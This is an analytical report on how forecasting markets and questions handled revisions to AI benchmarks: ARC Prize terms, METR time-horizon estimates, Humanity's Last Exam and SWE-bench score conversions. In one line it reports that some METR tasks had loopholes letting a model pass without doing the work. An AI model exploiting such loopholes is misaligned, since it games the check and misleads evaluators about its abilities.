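In 2026 the Grand Prize no longer depended on reaching the 85% threshold, and its terms changed between March and June. In a 19 March copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize was to go to the top score, however low, because this was version 2's last year as an official Kaggle contest. That copy dates from six days before the contest opened and may have been a draft. In a 19 June copy, the "Grand Prize" is an award for the best written account of a solution, which the judges mark on six equally weighted criteria.

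| Award | Terms in March | Terms in June |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | $500,000, including $425,000 for first place | $275,000, including $75,000 for first place |
| Best write-up | None | $275,000, called the Grand Prize |
| First eligible entry to reach 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $700,000 |

Under either set of terms, the Foundation would have paid a Grand Prize even if the best entry had scored 30%, because only the bonus depended on reaching 85%.

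The Foundation had scheduled the results for 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on version 2's private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The four teams shared the $150,000 bonus, although the June terms had promised it to the first team to reach the threshold. Either the terms changed again, or the Foundation used the discretion over awards that ARC Prize reserves in its general rules.

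It's less clear what Chen's Grand Prize was for. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says he won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize after posting that score. Faisal likewise describes 85% as the score that unlocks the Grand Prize, which doesn't match the June terms. The amounts suggest that Chen did win it. Faisal puts Chen's total at roughly $450,000 across the top-score and paper awards, but under the June terms, first place and a quarter of the bonus would come to only $112,500. Paper prizes alone are unlikely to explain the rest, since another team won first place for its paper.

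### When systems passed 85%

A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It places AI agents in small video games without telling them the rules or the goal. Its $700,000 Grand Prize requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, and nobody has claimed it.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score of 85% or more by any system | 20 December 2024 (o3-preview, 87.5%) | By 9 June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 89.2%) | 2 September 2026 (GPT-6, 99.95%) |
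| First by an eligible contest entry | Never; best score 53.5% in 2024 | Results of 4 December 2026 (four teams, best score 91.25%) | Not yet; best score 72.56% |

The June date for version 2 is the latest possible, because ARC Prize's table of results starts that day. Leading models had come close to 85% in the spring. IntuitionLabs lists 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, and 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The evaluation has 120 puzzles, so a model must solve 102 to reach 85%. Deep Think's score corresponds to about 101.5, so it seems to have missed the threshold by half a puzzle. Fractions are possible because some puzzles have more than one test grid.

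IntuitionLabs also lists 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one from Imbue, both built on other companies' models. These were probably scores on the public puzzles, which anyone can download and study in advance. A question that accepted public scores would have resolved before one that required scores on the hidden puzzles.

Going by the June date and counting systems of any kind, the wait between versions 1 and 2 was almost eighteen months, close to the gap between GLUE and SuperGLUE. Version 3 lasted about half a year. However, according to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on it depended on software that carried the model's reasoning from one move to the next. No model has passed 81.2% with the Foundation's standard setup.

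### A market that promised not to change

The Manifold user Jacob Pfau wrote the end-of-2025 market while the contest still used ARC-AGI-1. The market required a score of at least 85% on the private set of Chollet's benchmark. Under its description, "this question will not change" if the organisers changed the Grand Prize requirements in 2025. On 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement, the market stood at 49%. One trader was already complaining that a switch to harder puzzles would be unfair to people who had worked on solutions.

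Pfau's promise specified the 85% threshold but not the version of the test. Version 2 also has a private set, so a score of 85% on it would fit the promise too. The words "(v1, 2024 dataset)" were later added to the title, which settled the matter. A list of related markets on Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* still had the old title on 23 February 2025, and a similar list on Manifold had the new one by 24 May. The edit therefore came within about two months of version 2's release, most likely in response to it.

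The price on 24 May was 7%. The contest no longer used version 1, so teams had no official way to submit an entry for it, which may explain the seemingly low price for the easier version. Specifying a version in a question protects it from a switch to a harder test only if someone still runs the old test under the conditions the question requires.

The market was at 12% in late October and 10% on 24 November, when it appeared beside Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*. The right answer was No for either version, because the Foundation hadn't paid a Grand Prize and no eligible entry had come near 85%. A trader who ignored the title and read only the line about performance could have pointed to o3-preview's 87.5%, but that score came from the "semi-private" set that the Foundation uses to test commercial models, and the market specified the private set.

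### A market on the public puzzles

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Manifold market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* for systems that the prize excluded. The market followed a second leaderboard, which the Foundation had set up for systems that use the internet. That leaderboard used the public puzzles and offered no prizes, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Greenblatt's market had a separate deadline for each of several years and limited the cost of a run to about $10,000.

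The question for the earliest deadline, 1 January 2025, resolved No because of the cost limit. The o3 preview scored 83% on the public puzzles within that limit and passed 85% only in a much more expensive run. One trader sold at a loss and admitted trading before reading the detailed rules.

On 20 June 2025, traders gave a 91% chance that a model would reach 85% by the next deadline, 1 January 2026. The description doesn't mention a version, but this price makes it fairly clear that they had version 1 in mind. The released o3 had scored 3% on version 2 two months earlier, and a jump to 85% by the end of the year would have been very unlikely.

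On 29 October 2025, Manifold showed a probability of 82% for this deadline and 12% for Pfau's market. Both concerned a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2025. The 70-point gap came from differences in which systems were eligible and which puzzles they had to solve.

Greenblatt also wrote that he would resolve his own market Yes if a contest entry reached 85% on the private puzzles, unless there was a clear reason to think the system would do worse on the public ones. At the time, the private and public leaderboards both used version 1. The contest's move to version 2 made this promise safer to keep, since an entry that scores 85% on the harder puzzles would almost certainly do so on the easier ones.

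### "Or an officially designated successor"

Other Manifold markets, created after the release of version 2, allow for further versions. *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* and *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* accept a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor" during an official contest.

Because the clause says "or", a successor can only add another way to reach Yes, and a system that passes the old test still counts. This makes the clause more lenient than one that moves the whole question to a new test. ARC-AGI-3 is the obvious candidate, but it made no difference in 2026. The best contest entry on it, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027.

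On 24 May 2025, the market with the 2026 deadline was at 5% and the one with the 2027 deadline was at 35%. No was the correct resolution for the 2026 market because the prize went unclaimed. The 2027 market rose to 55% by 16 December 2025, according to Manifold, then slipped to 46% in early February 2026 and 45% on 17 June.

In the spring of 2026 a trading bot estimated the chance at about 12%. Its stated reasons were that the best eligible score was 24%, 61 points below the threshold, and that only eight months remained. It also treated the release of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the Foundation expected nobody to win the version 2 prize. The estimate now looks far too low, because the winning score rose by 67 points in a year.

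### When the score and the prize come apart

The 2027 market resolves Yes only if the Foundation announces and awards "any portion of the $1 million Grand Prize", so a high enough score isn't sufficient by itself. In 2026 there was no $1 million Grand Prize. The whole prize fund for version 2 was $700,000, and two awards were called "Grand Prize", one for the best write-up on version 2 and the other for a perfect score on version 3.

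If the Foundation publishes a new test or changes the threshold, the market instead goes by the first "public, binding commitment to pay out" the ARC Grand Prize, or the payout itself. A literal reading of this rule could have settled the market months before any entry reached 85%, because the June terms already committed the Foundation to giving a Grand Prize to the best write-up. Traders evidently didn't read it that way in June, when they still had the market at 45%.

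If Chen did win the Grand Prize, the December results lead to Yes under either rule, because he scored above 85% and the Foundation paid him. The rules would have conflicted if the judges had instead preferred the write-up of a team that scored 80%. The main rule requires the winning submission to reach 85%, so it would have led to No, while the fallback would have led to Yes.

Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* avoids the conflict by resolving on the prize payout, whatever test or threshold applies. But a change in the prize rules can then resolve the question without any change in what AI systems can do. At one point, traders gave a 40% chance to 2025–2026 and 38% to 2027–2028.

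### A title with no version

The Metaculus question *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* refers to "the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) benchmark", which was the original name of version 1. On 3 January 2025, the median forecast among its 11 forecasters was 13 July 2025, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 5 February 2025 to 2 February 2026.

Two weeks earlier, o3-preview had scored 87.5%. Forecasters still put most of the probability on later dates, so they apparently thought the result didn't count or hadn't yet updated their predictions. If any system could qualify on version 1, the answer was 20 December 2024, earlier than the middle half of the forecasts. If the question moved to version 2, the answer was probably in the spring of 2026, later than that range. The date could fall inside the range only under a compromise, such as version 1 with a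 limit on costs.

Greenblatt's market shows how much a cost limit can matter, and Metaculus' title also doesn't mention one. Adding "version 1" to the title would have ruled out the later dates, but a resolver would still have had to decide whether an expensive preview run qualified.

### Naming the column and the contestant

Good Judgment Open took the opposite approach. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) directs readers to the "ARC-AGI-2" column of the Foundation's leaderboard and describes which button to click to see it. Commercial models also appear in that column, so the question specifies the contest's first-prize winner. It also excludes disqualified entries and allows for a postponed deadline.

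The question opened on 18 July 2025 and resolved in the range from 20% to 30%, in line with the winning score of 24.03%. The 17 forecasters had given that range a probability of 54%, the range from 30% to 45% a probability of 28%, and a score of 85% or higher a probability of only 1%.

Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was similarly exact. It named the contest, its public leaderboard and a date, 31 August 2025. Specifying the public leaderboard was necessary because the contest showed scores on the semi-private puzzles until it ended and then ranked teams on the private ones. The median forecast among 124 forecasters was 23.95%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from about 22% to 26.7%.

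Manifold had a looser version, listed in October and November 2025 as "ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?". Under its description, only the prize-winning entry counted, but the title could easily be read as covering any system. The market's probability rose from 6% on 29 October to 19% on 24 November, and some traders discussed new commercial models until another asked what those had to do with the market. The title was later changed to *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*.

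The market resolved No on 5 December 2025. According to IntuitionLabs, the Foundation reported on the same day that a system from the company Poetiq had a verified score of 54% on version 2. The system has a commercial model write, run and correct a program for each puzzle.

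## METR's time horizons and Humanity's Last Exam: revisions that kept the same name

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Traders on Manifold have bet on whether the best model would pass 12, 16 or 24 hours in 2026. METR has since changed the tasks, software and statistics behind its estimates, and each change altered the estimates for older models. In March 2026 a correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from above 12 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes without a new run of the model.

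### How success rates become a number of hours

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, according to its results dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. It uses estimates for tasks that have no reliable human time.

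A model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of *h* and β are those that best match the model's successes and failures. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which would be one hour for this model.

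A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks solved. A time horizon also depends on human completion times and the shape of the curve fitted to the results, so it can change even if every pass and fail stays the same.

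### Time Horizon 1.1

METR released its first time horizon estimates, now called Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025 and replaced them with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 to 228. Among the remaining tasks, it changed the definition of 27, the human completion time for 13, and both for another 13, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged. The faulty tasks mostly had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

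METR had changed or removed 40% of its original tasks, almost the same share as in Epoch AI's later revision of FrontierMath. Both organisations kept the old results available under a version number. The FrontierMath corrections raised scores, but METR's revision raised recent models' horizons and lowered those of the oldest models it retested, which made progress look faster.

METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had a 1.0 figure. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed extensive changes to the software, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

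| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These seven models rank in the same order in both columns, and most of the changes are within the wide margins of error. GPT-5's new 95% interval, for example, runs from 117 to 480 minutes. But forecasting questions usually depend on the central estimate, which can cross a threshold even when the change is well within the margin of error.

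For example, GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, was the first model to pass two hours on the 1.0 figures, but on the 1.1 figures the first was o3, from April 2025, which passed by one minute. Even that margin is doubtful, because in a separate comparison on the new tasks, METR got 116 minutes for o3 with the old software and 119 with the new, both under two hours.

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The comparison of testing software supports this, though not perfectly. On the old tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164.

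The revision also changed the estimated doubling time, the number of days it takes the leading models' horizon to double:

| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 (days) | Time Horizon 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The second row implies that horizons grew by a factor of about 6.9 a year, up from 4.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating. A forecast of a doubling time of about 165 days would have looked right before the revision but too long after it.

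### The March correction

On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. As METR explains, the old method penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

METR made the correction by refitting the curves to results it already had. On 20 February it had first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it revised the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, so the model no longer passed a 12-hour threshold.

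Another reasonable change to the analysis could put the model's horizon back above 12 hours. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, which probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If that range applies to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about 15 to 18 hours.

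| Analysis of the same Opus 4.6 runs | 50% horizon | At least 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| First published estimate | About 14.5 hours | Yes |
| After the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes | No |
| Correction, but only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | No |
| Correction, allowing for failed human attempts | Roughly 15 to 18 hours | Yes |

The private-task figure leaves out the roughly 15% of the suite that is public. METR traces nearly all of the drop to a few long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate. If so, the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

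Very short tasks also affect the horizon estimate. When METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that record is better than its real one. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose above five hours and later fell back below it. In January it went from 4 hours 49 minutes under Time Horizon 1.0 to 5 hours 20 minutes under 1.1, an increase that involved new runs of the same model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours, from a METR data file read in October 2026. The drop is likely due to the March correction.

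The correction generally moved 80% horizons in the opposite direction, because a steeper curve reaches 80% at a longer task length. It would therefore have made Metaculus' question *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, about Anthropic models on the scale of Claude Opus 4, slightly easier to resolve, while it made questions about 50% horizons harder. The practical difference was small, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was between one and two hours.

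### Beyond 16 hours

Since 8 May 2026, the dashboard has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added the warning on the same day that it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version, but none is longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. If a model solves most of these 31 tasks, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the suite "nearly saturated".

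In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval, for a model METR had already tested, was wider than the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of her forecast, which covered models that didn't yet exist.

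METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

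Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the same account, the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The coverage also mixed up the versions. Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original chart, from March 2025, showed one every seven months. After the January revision, METR got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which is close to four months. Because the chart kept its name, a reader comparing the two news reports with METR's first paper would find two different "original" trends.

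Outside researchers have checked how much the figures depend on METR's methods. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. If the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A question about the doubling time is therefore less sensitive to a change in statistical methods than one about the horizon in hours. A change of tasks can still affect it, since Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by 21%.

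Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A suite with a different share of tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range could easily give a different trend.

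### How forecasting questions treat a revised horizon

Four Manifold markets on METR's figures handle revisions differently, and none specifies whether the first published value or a later correction counts for a model that METR has already measured.

| Subject of the market | What decides it | Treatment of revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon for a model released by 31 August 2026 | METR's "headline" result | No rule on corrections; N/A possible if a new suite is hard to compare |
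| Longest horizon in 2026 | Longest horizon "as measured by METR" by the end of the year | No rule, but thresholds can resolve early |
| Doubling time in 2026 | Best fit as of 31 December 2026 | Uses an updated suite if it is comparable; no explicit rule on corrected values |
| Doubling of the 2025 record in under seven months | Published data from METR or a successor organisation | Requires an equivalent method; no rule on corrected values |

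Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* splits the possible outcomes into ranges. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 falls in the 12-to-16-hour range, and the corrected one falls in the 8-to-12-hour range by a single minute. If Opus 4.6 had remained the best model, the March correction would have changed which traders were paid. The market closes two months after the cut-off for new models, which gives METR time to publish results but also more time to revise them.

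The creator expected METR to add longer tasks and allowed the question to resolve N/A if METR stopped publishing a headline figure and its later evaluations were hard to compare with those of mid-2025. A modelling correction doesn't trigger this clause, since the tasks and the headline figure remain. "Headline" most naturally means the number METR currently displays, but a trader could argue that it means the one METR announced.

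Traders had some warning that the measure might not last the year. A commenter on the market shared a small poll of METR staff about the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance to more than 16 hours and a 29% chance to more than 32, assuming METR still reported a comparable figure. They also gave about a 40% chance that the question would end up ambiguous, which another commenter said "seems pretty bad".

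Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has separate thresholds from 6 to 50 hours, and those "passed early can be resolved early", which makes the first published value more important. On 20 February, a resolver could have declared both the 12-hour and 14-hour thresholds passed, but two weeks later the estimate for Opus 4.6 was below both. The rules don't cover whether an early resolution can be reversed, or whether a threshold stays passed after METR lowers the estimate.

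Later models probably made the 12-hour case moot. If GPT-6 Astra's "work week" means about 40 hours, the thresholds up to 36 hours should resolve Yes, and the one for more than 40 hours depends on METR's exact figure. Traders gave that last threshold 14% while even the 6-hour threshold was still open. One trader anticipated the difficulty, commenting that the outcome "might depend on the methodology announced by METR for those longer tasks".

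The third market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies an item from a forecasting survey by AI Digest. It resolves to the trend as of the last day of the year, and the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the final decision. According to a comment on the survey's method, the doubling time is calculated from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons of all models that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record.

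Revising an old model's horizon changes this slope even if the new models' results stay the same. A trader pointed out that Time Horizon 1.1 had raised the figures for late 2025, which makes growth in 2026 look slower. A three-month doubling time means a 16-fold increase over a year. Starting from Opus 4.5's old value of 4 hours 49 minutes, that would require a horizon of 77 hours. Starting from the January value it would require 85 hours, and from the 4.9 hours in METR's later data, 78. (The line in the real calculation runs through several models, so the effect there is less direct.)

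The same market switches to an updated suite if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". The November update has longer tasks, which is consistent with being a clear successor. But it also adds more open-ended work, which makes it less likely that a ten-hour task in the new suite is about as hard as a ten-hour task in the old one.

A revision can also change a question's baseline. Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* measured growth from 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR originally estimated that model's time horizon at 56 minutes, so doubling required 112 minutes, which GPT-5 was the first to reach, in August. Version 1.1 raised the estimate to 60 minutes, so doubling required 120, and o3 had reached 121 in April. The answer is Yes either way because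 both dates are within seven months, but a market with a three-month limit would have resolved No on the old figures and Yes on the new ones.

METR's dashboard lets readers switch between the two versions. After the May update, its explanatory text still gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, although the version 1.1 estimate from January was 3 hours 34 minutes. If a question asks only for the figure "on METR's website", a resolver could use either.

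### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500 when its organisers removed faulty questions and ones whose answers were easy to find online. A system that answered half of the 3,000 correctly could score anywhere from 40% to 60% on the remaining 2,500, depending on how many of the 500 removed questions it had got right. The actual change in score was probably much smaller, but a resolver would need the system's answers to each question to calculate it.

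Errors remained in the shorter exam. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers covered different questions and judged them differently.

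Chemistry and biology make up less than a fifth of the exam. If FutureHouse's rate applied to all of those questions, about 5% of the exam would have a wrong answer in the key. As with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, that hardly matters for a forecasting question with a threshold of 40% but would matter a great deal for one at 95%.

Another team released a corrected edition, HLE-Verified, in early 2026. It kept or repaired roughly 1,800 of the 2,500 questions and set the rest aside as uncertain. The original kept its name and its place on the main leaderboards, so a forecasting question that mentions only "Humanity's Last Exam" still most naturally refers to the original 2,500-question exam. The Good Judgment Open question about December 2026 relies on a named dashboard, so if the dashboard's owners switched to corrected answers before then, the wording would favour resolving it by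 the new scores.

Metaculus listed a community question on the best score on the "full" exam before 2026, with a forecast of 56.3. "Full" distinguished the whole exam from the questions without images, which were the only ones some developers reported scores on. But it didn't clearly identify a version, because the full exam had 3,000 questions at launch and was later cut to 2,500.

In this case the forecast was too high for the choice of exam version to matter much. The top score on the dashboard Good Judgment Open chose was 38.3% in February 2026, or about 958 of the 2,500 questions. Even if that system had answered all 500 removed questions correctly, it would have scored only 48.6% on the original exam.

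## Can a threshold be converted from one version to another?

Suppose a forecasting question asks when a system will score 90% on a benchmark, and most developers then move to a new version. A resolver might want to know which score on the new version is equivalent to 90% on the old one. The conversion is exact only if one version contains the other and someone has scored the system on the tasks the smaller version leaves out; otherwise it is an estimate. For a conversion from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, estimates based on individual models range from about 50% to 82%.

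### When one version contains the other

A system's score on a full benchmark is a weighted average of its score on a subset and its score on the remaining tasks. If the subset holds a share *w* of the tasks:

full score = *w* × subset score + (1 − *w*) × score on the rest

SWE-bench Verified holds 500 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, so *w* is about 0.218. A system that scores 90% on Verified earns 19.6 percentage points of its full SWE-bench score from those tasks. The other 1,794 tasks can add from 0 to 78.2 points, so the full score could be anywhere from 19.6% to 97.8%.

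The formula is more useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. o3's 71.7% on Verified would have contributed 15.6 points to its score on the full set. To reach the 50% threshold in Manifold's 2024 market, o3 would have had to solve about 44% of the remaining tasks, a rate 0.61 times its Verified score. GPT-4o's two scores imply that it solved about 11% of the remaining tasks, only 0.34 times its Verified score.

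The width of the range depends only on *w*. It was 4.6 points when OpenAI ran 477 of Verified's 500 tasks. For MATH-500 it is 90 points in principle, but because the 500 problems were drawn at random, the score on the rest can be predicted to within sampling error.

### Linking in educational testing

Exam publishers face the same problem when they replace a test. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a US National Research Council report on comparing school tests, explains that a formula can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius exactly, but any link between scores on two tests contains some error.

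The simplest way to convert a threshold is to run the same AI systems on both versions, plot one score against the other, fit a curve and read off the new score at the old threshold. If no system has been run on both versions, a third test covering the same content can link them, provided that some systems have been run on it and the old version, and others on it and the new version.

A link can predict scores without making them interchangeable. Scores are interchangeable only if the tests measure the same skill with equal reliability and the relation between the scores is the same in every group of test takers. The skill can be a mixture, as Dorans et al. (2014) point out in *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions*, but it must be the same mixture on both tests. Dorans and Holland (2000) proposed ways to measure how much a link differs between groups in *Population Invariance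 and the Equatability of Tests*. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, however, treats equal reliability as more of a convenience than a requirement.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro measure different skills. Verified contains only Python tasks, while Pro's public set also covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI reports that the average Pro fix changes 107 lines across four files, and that models generally do better on Go and Python than on TypeScript or JavaScript.

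The two tests come much closer to being equally reliable. The standard error of a single run is about 1.8 points both for a score of 80% on Verified's 500 tasks and for a score of 46% on Pro's 731.

The relation between the tests differs between groups, partly because the choice of scaffold affects some developers' models more than others. GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% on Pro when CAIS ran it with a bare command-line scaffold, and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% with the bare scaffold, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported. A conversion based on Claude models' scores with the bare scaffold would therefore be wrong for GPT models.

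### Converting 90% on Verified

Subtracting a fixed number of points is a poor way to convert scores, because systems can lose different amounts. *SWE-ABS* (2026) re-graded systems on Verified using stricter tests. Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 16.4 points, from 74.4% to 58.0%. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by only 3.8 points, from 13.2% to 9.4%, and subtracting 16.4 would have given it a negative score.

Odds work better than percentage points. A score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, because the system solves four tasks for each one it fails. The stricter tests divided Opus 4.5's odds by 2.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 1.5, and those two factors are much closer to each other than the two models' drops in points. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because dividing the odds by a constant then becomes subtracting a constant.

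Here is the calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro:

1. The odds are 0.809/0.191 = 4.24 on Verified and 0.459/0.541 = 0.85 on Pro.
2. Pro therefore divides the model's odds by about 5.
3. A score of 90% on Verified has odds of 9, and 9 divided by 5 is 1.8.
4. Odds of 1.8 correspond to a score of 1.8/2.8, or about 64%.

The two scores come from different testers. Anthropic measured the 80.9% itself, averaging five runs, while Scale AI used its own scaffold and limits to measure the 45.9%, with a margin of 3.6 points either way. That margin alone puts the converted threshold between 61% and 68%. Using Anthropic's own Pro score of 52.0% instead gives 70%.

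Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues ran 23 models on both tests, five times each, with nearly the same scaffold (*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, 2026). The table shows the same calculation for some of these models.

| Model | Who ran the tests | Verified | Pro | Pro equivalent of 90% on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (Verified), Scale AI (Pro) | 80.9% | 45.9% | 64% |
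| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | 52.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gupta and colleagues | 80.5% | 54.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Gupta and colleagues | 80.2% | 59.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gupta and colleagues | 72.4% | 57.8% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gupta and colleagues | 96.6% | 79.5% | 55% |

Nineteen of the 23 models give an answer between 71% and 77%, and the median is 74%. None gives 64%, so that figure mostly reflects the mix of testers.

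The 82% from Qwen3-Coder-Next looks too high. Alibaba, which developed the model, published a Pro score of 44.3%, more than 13 points below the one in the table. Part of the gap may come from copying fixes from the projects' later history, which Gupta and colleagues found inflates the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for seven models tested on two scaffolds with that history removed. The percentages calculated from those scores range from 68% to 76% with either scaffold, but individual models' percentages differ between scaffolds. DeepSeek-V3.2's, for example, is 76% with one and 68% with the other.

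Limits on turns and cost can matter even more. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's first results on Pro and 41.8% on its current leaderboard, where most models get up to 250 turns per task instead of 50, with no cap on cost. Combined with GPT-5's 72.8% on Verified, the first score gives a converted threshold of 51% and the second gives 71%. Scores on Verified also vary with the set-up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for Claude Sonnet 4 that range from 64.9% to 72.7% depending on the scaffold.

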